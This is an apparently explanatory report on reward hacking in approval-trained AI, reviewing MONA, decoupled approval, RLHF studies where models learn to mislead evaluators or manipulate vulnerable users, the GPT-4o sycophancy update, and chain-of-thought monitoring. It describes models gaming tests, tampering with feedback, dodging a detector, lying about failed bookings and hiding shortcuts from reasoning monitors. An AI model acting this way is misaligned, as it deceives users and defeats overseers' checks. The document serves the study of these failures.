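Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about these incentives, using a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a reward that training counts toward that action. For the second action in a five-step task, the theorem gives these results:

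| Training | What the agent has an incentive to control |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | the states and rewards at steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| MONA | the state that the action immediately produces, the immediate reward, and the approval |

The proof works by tracing the arrows from the action to the rewards that count toward it. The action affects the next state, which affects the state after that, and so on to the end of the task. Ordinary training counts the rewards from all these states, so each state is on a path from the action to a reward that counts. MONA counts only the rewards at step 2, so no path through a later state leads to a reward that counts.

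The agent can still game approval by making the overseer expect good results from a bad action, but it no longer gains by preparing a trick that would benefit it later.

### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solve short programming problems. The model first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should return, and then wrote a program that had to pass them. This setup imitates work that people can't fully check without the agent's help.

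A separate copy of Gemini rated the tests from 0 to 1. It checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 points per character. The rating of the tests counted for a tenth as much as the program's score.

Suppose the model can write either thorough or easy tests, and the rater gives both sets 0.9. With the thorough tests, a 200-character program passes seven out of ten and scores 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With the easy tests, a 100-character program passes all ten and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

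| Tests | Weighted rating of tests | Score for program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Easy | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training therefore pushes the model toward easy tests. MONA removes this incentive because the program's score affects only how the model learns to write programs.

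The researchers trained ten models with each method. The MONA models earned less of the measured reward than the ordinarily trained models but did better on high-quality tests that were not used in training.

After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training was asked for a program that sorts a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned whatever list it received. Leaving out the sorting command made the program eight characters shorter, which was worth 0.016 points. The MONA model's program sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinarily trained model came to repeat one test and write a program that always returned the same value.

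MONA did not reward thoroughness, because the rater ignored it. The MONA models probably wrote varied tests because they already tended to, and training didn't discourage it. If easy tests were more likely to be correct, the rating alone could favor them, and MONA would not prevent that.

The experiment is unusually well controlled because both methods used the same ratings and rewards, and differed only in whether training passed the program's score back to the step in which the model wrote the tests. The result therefore concerns the length of the training horizon. It doesn't show whether approval is better than an outcome reward, because both groups of models received an approval reward for their tests and an outcome reward for their programs.

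The researchers also designed the task to make hacking easy to observe. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they instructed it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. The results show that ordinary training can produce this kind of hacking, but they don't show how often it would happen in normal use.

### Blocking the camera

Another experiment used a game on a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner, and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per move. The game ends when the camera detects a box going in, or after 50 moves. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push in the first.

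To set the approval reward, Farquhar and colleagues first calculated the best policy under a corrected score, which gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for any further box. The approval for a move was the expected corrected score from then on under this policy. The overseer in this experiment was therefore ideal, with a correct idea of the task and accurate forecasts.

The table shows how agents controlled by small neural networks behaved after training. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the percentages, which come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The last two columns follow from the percentages if we ignore the penalty for moves and assume that each hacked game puts two boxes in the hole.

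| Training | Games hacked | Games played as intended | Measured points per game | True points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 1.91 | 0.08 |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By the measured score, the agent that almost always cheats looks nearly twice as good as the one that does what the designers want.

MONA might have avoided the hack only because its agents never happened to try it. To rule this out, the researchers took an agent that always blocked the camera and continued its training with MONA. The agent stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch.

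In a simpler version without neural networks, the researchers varied the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agents were trained to optimize. Agents with a one-step horizon did not block the camera, while agents with a long enough horizon did. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's forecasts, the agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, agents trained at some horizons could do the task without learning to block the camera.

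How far ahead an agent can safely look depends on how long the hack takes. When the game was modified so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agents could look further ahead without learning to cheat. A designer who doesn't know the possible hacks can't know how long they take, and would have to choose a cautious horizon.

### Why the forecast must not depend on what happened

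Letting the overseer see how things turned out before rating an action would restore the incentive that MONA removes. Approval would then depend on later states, which the action can affect, so the agent would again have a reason to control those states.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a third experiment, in which a language model summarized loan applications and then decided on them. Ordinary training led the model to use information it was supposed to ignore, while MONA did not. The researchers then replaced the overseer's forecast with an outcome. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the summary's approval depended on how good that decision was. The forbidden information affected the decisions again, even though training still went one step at a time. The model being trained couldn't coordinate with its own later step, but it could learn to write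 summaries that steered the frozen copy.

A more accurate forecaster can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer sets up a prediction market, in which traders bet on the reward the agent will eventually get. Traders who notice that an action prepares a successful hack will predict a high reward, and the overseer will approve the action without understanding why it works.

MONA's mathematical guarantee has the same weakness, because it covers only measured reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert would earn after the agent's action, the agent will earn at least as much reward as the expert. If the expert is perfect, the agent will earn as much as any agent can. In the camera game, an overseer who perfectly forecast measured points would approve of blocking the camera. The overseer therefore has to forecast how much an action will contribute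 to what people want, which can be very different from the score.

The researchers describe a range of possible overseers. The most cautious approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task in the overseer's own way. A less restrictive one judges how useful the action looks, assuming the agent will continue the work. They expect this kind to be right most often. At the other extreme, the overseer watches the whole task and passes the final reward back to each action, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

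The rule against using outcomes has some exceptions. In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, a co-author recommends showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This would catch simple mistakes, and MONA already gives the agent an incentive to control the state its action immediately produces.

### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

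In March 2026 Heath tested the camera game with an overseer that had to learn from examples. Heath trained two simple classifiers on moves from sampled games, one to estimate the probability that the agent would behave as intended and the other to estimate the probability that it would hack. Approval was the first probability minus the second, so a move with a 70 percent chance of intended behavior and a 10 percent chance of hacking would score 0.6.

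The best agent trained with a learned overseer never hacked in testing, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of games, compared with 99.9 percent under the ideal overseer. The learned-overseer agent's average true score, including the penalty for moves, was −0.363. An agent that used all 50 moves without getting a box into the hole would score −0.5.

MONA therefore lost most of its usefulness, and it is unclear how much of its safety remained. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the longer sequence needed to cheat with two. Heath acknowledges that weak training may explain why the agent didn't hack. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have made the agent more capable, led it to hack, or both.

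The learned overseer also needed examples of hacking to train its second classifier. MONA is meant for situations where nobody can recognize a hack, so a harder test would use an overseer that has learned only what good work looks like. Heath's figures for ordinary training and the ideal overseer come from the original data, so they don't independently confirm the earlier result.

### Flattering answers and missed strategies

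MONA can't prevent an agent from getting approval with a single flattering answer (sycophancy, covered in the next section), because no later step is involved. Training a chatbot on ratings of individual answers already works one step at a time, so MONA would change nothing.

Farquhar and colleagues found a single-step hack in their own programming task. The model sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected output without solving the problem. MONA alone would have rewarded this, but such programs were long, and the reward included a length penalty that made them not worthwhile. MONA's success in this task therefore depended partly on the designers' use of a length penalty to discourage a simpler way to cheat.

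The researchers argue that replacing multi-step hacks with single-step ones is still progress, because a single action gives the agent fewer ways to interfere with its evaluation, and designers can choose steps small enough that none does serious damage. This argument depends on the steps being small. An overseer can easily judge a click, but if one step is a week of unsupervised work, the agent could disable an alarm and exploit its absence within that step, and MONA would offer no protection.

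A reader of the blog post objected that an agent trained this way might learn to do things that look good to the overseer but accomplish nothing. One of the authors replied that the agent can still be useful if the overseer occasionally makes mistakes. If the overseer wrongly approves of opening a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, it can approve of going back at the next step. This reply works for errors the overseer can see afterwards, and the author was discussing fairly weak agents. It is less reassuring for a capable agent whose mistakes all look like good work.

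Another reader asked why the overseer shouldn't just choose the actions itself. MONA is useful when recognizing a good action is easier than thinking of one. In the programming task, the rater only had to check whether individual tests were correct, yet the models' programs improved during training. An agent can also work faster than its overseer, or propose a new strategy and explain why it would work.

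Even so, MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly, so training with MONA would have discouraged it.

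Go has an exact measure of success, so AlphaGo's designers could trust the outcome even when they didn't understand a move. In tasks where the measure may be wrong, a strange strategy with a high score could be a good idea or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. The case for MONA is therefore strongest when people trust neither the score nor their ability to detect cheating. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

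MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacking, but an agent could still do it. Each step toward a hack could happen to look best to the overseer. An agent might also have acquired goals of its own, or be reward-seeking and believe that later results count toward its reward. It could then choose an action that commits its future self to a plan, even though training never rewarded such planning.

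### Rating an action the agent did not take

MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to corrupt the rating it is about to receive. Uesato and colleagues developed decoupled approval to remove some of that incentive. At each step, the method draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, and the overseer rates the other. Training then changes the probability of the rated action.

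Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the computer records. At first, the agent chooses each action half the time. Under decoupled approval, the four combinations of action taken and action rated are equally likely.

| Action carried out | Action rated | Deserved rating | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
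| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 10 |

With ordinary approval, the overseer always rates the action the agent carries out. Work then gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, work gets an average of (1 + 11) ÷ 2 = 6 and tampering gets (0 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5. Tampering raises both averages by 5 points, so work stays ahead by 1 point, which is the difference the overseer intended.

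The extra points cancel for the same reason that a baseline does in GRPO. They depend only on the action the agent carried out, which is independent of the rated action, so they make learning noisier but don't change its average direction.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change the feedback by moving the blocks. The overseer was a neural network that had already learned the game from its true rewards.

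| Training | Games with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Task reward with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Task reward that moving the blocks can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate probably came from bumping them by accident. Decoupled approval matched that rate. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 percent. Each result is an average of only two training runs.

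The biggest drop in tampering came from replacing the task reward with approval, even without decoupling. The approval-trained agents looked only one step ahead, so they tampered when they came across the blocks while collecting apples but didn't go looking for them. But the training horizon wasn't the only difference, because they also received detailed advice at every step from a network that could already play, which could explain much of their higher task score. The comparison between approval with and without decoupling is cleaner because both used the same overseer.

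The detector failed because the agent learned to avoid triggering it. Uesato and colleagues had trained the detector to recognize tampering, and it ended the game when it was more than 50 percent confident. The agent began alternating between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of games. Decoupled approval needs no detector because it removes the benefit of tampering.

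The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every action's rating. Uesato and colleagues point out that some actions could raise only their own ratings. Suppose that tampering adds 10 points only to its own rating. If the agent tampers with probability p, tampering gets an average rating of 10p, while work still gets 1. The agent therefore learns to tamper more if it already tampers more than 10 percent of the time, and less if it tampers less often than that. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough.

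Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder, because the overseer must imagine the results of an action that is never taken. Decoupling may be impossible for a language model's answers. An action such as moving a block can be described without being carried out, but a flattering answer affects the overseer as soon as they read it to rate it.

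## Deception in models trained to please an audience

Approval training rewards a model for what its judge believes about an answer, so an answer that misleads the judge can earn as much reward as a good one. The risk is greatest when the judge has less information than the model. Researchers have trained models to please hurried evaluators, simulated users and simulated customers, and all the models became more misleading in some way. Only one of the experiments also trained the same models to be correct, so it is the most useful for separating the effect of approval from the effect of training in general.

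### What a false claim can earn

Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight, and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. The assistant can report the error, which lets the user book elsewhere, or claim that the booking went through.

| Reply | Value to the user | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| "The booking failed" | 6 | 20% |
| "Your flight is booked" | 0 | 90% |

Training on thumbs-up ratings favors the false claim, even though that claim leaves the user without a flight. Some users might check before rating, but even if all of them give the lie a thumbs-down, it still gets more approval unless over 78 percent of users check (0.9 × 0.22 is about 0.2). Asking for the rating after the travel date would expose the lie, but rewarding later outcomes also brings back the incentives that MONA removes.

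If the model occasionally makes the false claim by chance, training then makes the claim more likely, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

A judge's opinions, like gaps in the judge's information, can lead a model to deceive. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken opinion or praising weak work. A user who is sure of a wrong answer will usually be more pleased by agreement than by correction. Sycophancy becomes deception when the user believes what the model says and the model gains from that belief.

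When answers are simply right or wrong, the approval rate has two parts:

approval = share right × approval of right answers + share wrong × approval of wrong answers.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and its judge approves 70 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. Its approval rate is 55 percent. If its wrong answers become convincing enough to win approval 65 percent of the time, the rate rises to 67.5 percent. To reach that rate through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right about 92 percent of the time. On hard questions, learning to argue better may be much easier than becoming that accurate.

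### Better at convincing than at being right

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots on approval. People judge a sample of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot trains on those predictions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether RLHF makes a model more correct or only more convincing.

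In one task, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The second task was programming, where there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. They instead rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests.

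After training, 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for judging correctly. Three minutes is far too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), so the people judging answers had to rely partly on the model's argument.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
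|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest programming tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, people did worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

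The figures also show what kind of mistakes people made. If correctness stayed the same, the rise in approval equals the increase in wrong answers accepted minus the increase in right answers rejected, and the rise in errors equals the sum of the two. In the first row, people accepted wrong answers 10.8 points more often and rejected right answers 4.8 points more often, so the model had become harder to judge in both directions as well as more persuasive. In the other two rows, essentially all the added errors came from accepting wrong answers.

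Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, since people used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds compared with 540). The original model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory or based on irrelevant evidence. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on running tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set, while the original model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set.

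Wen and colleagues also trained the models by rewarding only correct answers to the questions and programs that passed every test, with an average of 34 tests per problem. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the other rewards. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem.

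The comparison on the passage questions is harder to interpret than it looks because the correctness reward ignored the argument. Training therefore did not encourage the model to argue well, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. A model that argues badly misleads fewer people without being any more honest. The programming comparison avoids this problem, but both of its rewards came from tests, so it shows the benefit of more thorough checking rather than a difference between approval and task reward.

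It is also unclear whether the models had any internal sign that their answers were wrong. The researchers tried a type of detector that reads a model's internal activity and had been almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On the RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. The detector may have missed the signal, and only in that case would the wrong answers fit the everyday idea of a lie. Alternatively, the model may have had no such signal because it had learned a style of programming that passes simple tests.

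### Finding the users who reward bad advice

A company can also train a chatbot directly on its users' ratings, which are free and plentiful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with other language models playing the users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on conversations that these simulated users had rated especially high or low.

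In one task, a trip booking failed and the user disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim success, act as though the attempt had never happened, or suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another task, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. On political questions, the model already tended to agree with users, and training made it agree even with extreme views.

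The researchers then changed the mix of therapy users so that as few as 2 percent rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to that small group while still treating the others properly.

A small minority can have this effect because the model doesn't have to treat everyone the same. Suppose the 98 percent of users who are sensible reward good advice with +1 and harmful advice with −1, and the vulnerable 2 percent do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while giving each user the advice they reward earns 1. The difference is small, but a model that can tell the groups apart can gain it without losing any reward from the 98 percent. In this experiment, the background information described some users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the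 model still identified such users without so explicit a description.

This behavior is hard to find by testing. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 users would include only two of them on average. The model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Paid annotators are harder to target individually, because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer, but it can still learn tricks that work on most of them.

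Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when it made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the filter missed a subtler tactic. The model learned to talk users out of booking so that it wouldn't have to report an error.

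When the researchers let a trained model reason in private before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while explicitly reasoning about manipulating them. These justifications may not reflect what produced the answer, but a monitor looking for stated bad intentions would often find none.

The same model was trained on both groups of users and became harmful only toward those whose ratings favored harm. This is a useful comparison, although the experiment didn't compare approval with another reward. The researchers wrote the vulnerable users' preferences themselves, so the results show that a model can learn to find such users if they exist, but not how common they are among real people.

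### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account, describes the training and the decision to release the update.

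OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

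The checks before release had some of the same weaknesses as the training. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, but the measures for such trials include thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that the training now rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

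The release began on April 24. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to reduce the problem, then spent about a day restoring the previous version. It has since promised to treat problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the measurements look good.

This case shows that real user ratings can accompany a harmful change in a widely used product, which studies with simulated users could not show. It is much weaker evidence about the cause than an experiment would be, because several things changed together, OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment, and neither statement reports how often the model was sycophantic before and after the change. Testing a version with every change except the new reward would have shown how much the ratings contributed.

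### Selling, campaigning and posting

Sellers, politicians and social media accounts also depend on approval, and they compete for it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write product pitches, campaign statements and posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty judges with different personalities, each of whom picked the message they preferred. The model then learned to imitate the message most judges picked.

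A second version of the training also taught the model to predict the judges' comments. After training, GPT-4o checked new messages against the original descriptions and stories to flag false or harmful content. The table gives the results for false claims. The win rate is how often simulated judges preferred the trained model to the untrained one, so 50 percent means no improvement.

| Task | Model | Training | Win rate | False claims before | False claims after |
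|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | choices | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| | Qwen | choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | choices | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| | Llama | choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | choices | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| | Qwen | choices and comments | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | choices | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | Llama | choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
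| Social media | Qwen | choices | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| | Qwen | choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | choices | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| | Llama | choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The best-known figures from this study are in its abstract, which pairs some results from different models or versions of the training. It lists a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the Llama version that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7 percent rise in misrepresentation, and the version with the 14.0 percent rise gained 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with Qwen's increases of 22.3 percent in disinformation and 12.5 percent in populist rhetoric. The Llama version with that gain had increases of 26.2 and 8.5 percent. The social media figures both come from the same version of Qwen, which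 gained 7.5 points while its disinformation rose 188.6 percent.

Calling the gains "sales" is also misleading, because each judge had to choose one of two pitches. A gain of 6.3 points means the judges chose the trained model's pitch in 56.3 percent of contests.

Percentage increases make some small changes look large. In tests of 1,024 messages each, Qwen's 57.1 percent rise in sales misrepresentation was an increase from roughly 9 misleading pitches to 15, which could easily be chance. Its rise in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much less likely to be chance. But Llama's disinformation fell on the same task, from about 80 posts to 57, even as its win rate improved.

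### Did the false claims win the votes?

The false claims flagged in El and Zou's experiments were too rare to account for much of the models' improvement. El and Zou describe their results as a trade of honesty for competitive success, which implies that the false claims helped the models win. But a message already wins about half its contests against an equally good rival, so a lie can raise its chance of winning by at most 50 percentage points. After training with comments, 2.6 percent of Llama's pitches contained flagged misrepresentations, which could have added at most 1.3 of the 5.9 points it gained. For Qwen's posts, the limit is 2.4 of 7.5 points. The rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, or from exaggerations that GPT-4o didn't flag.

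Populist rhetoric may have mattered more, because it appeared in about 24 to 30 percent of the trained models' campaign statements. Its use rose in all four election runs, but populist language isn't necessarily false, so the increase is weaker evidence of deception.

The researchers report strong correlations between performance and misbehavior in eight of ten cases. Each correlation uses at most three data points, because there are only two trained versions of each model per task, plus the untrained model. With so few points, the correlation will usually be high whenever performance and misbehavior both rise after training.

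They also repeated the experiment with judges described by age, sex, education and income instead of personal biographies. Win rates improved about as much or more, but the changes in honesty were less consistent. On average, sales misrepresentation rose 18.0 percent and populism 19.3 percent. Election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell 5.7 percent.

The repeat also shows how much the measurements vary. The untrained Qwen model produced disinformation in 1.66 percent of its posts in the first experiment and 2.70 percent in the second, a difference of about one point that training can't explain. Qwen's rise to 4.79 percent in the first experiment is about three times as large as this difference, but most of the changes in sales are smaller than it. The study's margins of error come from running the GPT-4o check three times, so they don't cover differences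 between training runs.

In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, real people chose the trained Llama model's description 56.2 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated judges did. This makes the simulated judges a more credible measure of appeal, but it doesn't show that people were misled.

### Separating rivalry from approval

A comparison with the untrained model can't show whether any rise in false claims came from rivalry, from approval, or from further training of any kind. The design contains less rivalry than its title suggests. During training, both messages came from the same model, and neither could weaken the other. Picking the better of two independent messages is a way of rewarding approval, much like giving each message its own rating. (The prompted bidders in the Bidding Arena, by contrast, knew they had a competitor and lied far more often without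 any training.)

The judges also saw only the messages, so they could not check claims against the product descriptions or news stories behind them. A seller could describe a watch case as silicone even though the product description never mentioned the material. In one post, the trained model raised a bombing's reported death toll from 78 to 80. There is little reason to think the higher number made the post more appealing, so such errors may come from a general loss of accuracy rather than from anything the judges rewarded.

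Researchers could separate these explanations by changing how they choose the message for the model to imitate. If they chose at random, any rise in false claims would come from the extra training alone. If the same judges scored each message separately, the model would be trained on approval without competing against another message. Choosing the message that best matched the source would reward accuracy instead. Comparing these runs on the same products and stories would show much more about the reward's effect than comparing any one run with the untrained model.

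### Deceiving a test

A model can also cheat on an outcome reward, such as a point for each test that its program passes, if the tests are incomplete. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, notes that in mathematics, a checker that uses only the final answer gives the same score to a careful solution and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A long or confident answer may impress a person whose approval is the reward. Style doesn't affect the result of a test, but the test misses any flaw it doesn't measure.

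Passing an incomplete test is not always deception. When the model trained by Farquhar and colleagues passed its own tests without sorting anything, the checker was a program with no beliefs, and the reward didn't depend on what any person thought. The same is true of the programming models that Wen and colleagues trained on two simple tests. Training rewarded these models for passing the tests, not for misleading people. Their programs still misled people in the later evaluation, where people judged them using similar tests.

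Rewarding outcomes instead of approval protects against misleading answers only if the reward measures the outcome well. A reward based on two tests worsened people's judgement about as much as the reward models did, whereas a reward based on all the tests had a much smaller effect.

Outcome rewards encourage deception more directly when a person or monitor can take the reward away, because a model that cheats on a test then gains by hiding it. Developers often look for such cheating in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *CoT Monitoring* describes a trial of this method during the training of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. An ordinary GPT-4o model that read the reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the actions and final output. The researchers used the GPT-4o monitor to find and repair faulty tests while training continued.

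Such monitoring works only while the model writes openly about what it is doing. If training also penalizes the model for what the monitor reads, the model's reasoning becomes something else it produces for approval. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, a shortcut earns 1, and a penalty of 0.5 applies whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut the model mentions then earns 0.5, less than honest work, but one it doesn't mention still earns 1.

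### Pressure on written reasoning

Google described a similar case in its October 2026 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* on a new language model. A passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) examines a small training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model.

During training, terms related to cheating became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, while features suggesting cheating became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

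The model therefore probably cheated more, even though someone counting suspicious words would have seen a 61 percent fall and concluded that cheating was becoming much rarer. If the 26 percent rise applies to shortcuts themselves, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

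In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the reward process, and the model mentioned cheating at about the same rate throughout. This is fairly good evidence that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning it in the first run. That pressure may not have caused the 26 percent rise in shortcuts, because models often find more as training continues and the quoted passage doesn't give the number for the comparison run.

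Leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning also doesn't show that the model was trying to fool a monitor. Training could have discouraged certain words without teaching the model anything about who reads them. One test would be to tell the model in some runs that nobody will read its reasoning, and see whether it mentions its shortcuts again. If it still left them out, a learned habit of wording would be a better explanation than an attempt to hide them.

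## Whether approval-trained models behave well when nobody is judging

Suppose a company trains a model on an overseer's approval of its translations. The overseer reads all 20 pages of a translated manual and approves every one. The model may be aiming at an accurate translation, or at whatever its grader rewards. It may also have absorbed the overseer's standards and apply them as its own, much as adults keep to rules they learned as children. The 20 pages can't show which, because all of these models would have written the same ones. ("Aiming" here describes what a model's behavior depends on, not what it feels.)

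The differences appear once the overseer checks less. Suppose the next manual has 20 pages, the overseer reads only the first five, and the overseer has always insisted on a wrong translation of one technical term. A model that aims at accuracy is careful throughout and switches to the right term on page six. A model with the overseer's standards is just as careful but uses the wrong term to the end. A model that aims at the grader's reward has no reason to take care after page five.

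The best evidence so far comes from models trained mainly on outcomes. It concerns reward-seeking, in which a model changes its behavior based on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, since a model can habitually skip hard tests without any belief about a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave perfectly if it believes the grader rewards good work.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

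The simplest way to look for reward-seeking is to tell a model what the grader wants and see whether it complies. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, give an example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

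But models can recognize such tests. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty. Another thought the grader's stated preference was a trap.

The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training instead of the prompt. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treated the belief as an established fact. They then trained the model under test to predict the documents' text. The documents described what someone rewards or prefers but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no behavior to copy.

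Teaching a model a single belief isn't enough to show whose approval it aims for. If it starts writing list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) after learning that the grader rewards them, it may be doing so because it concluded that users like them too. In early trials, a model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leadership agreed, and started using them.

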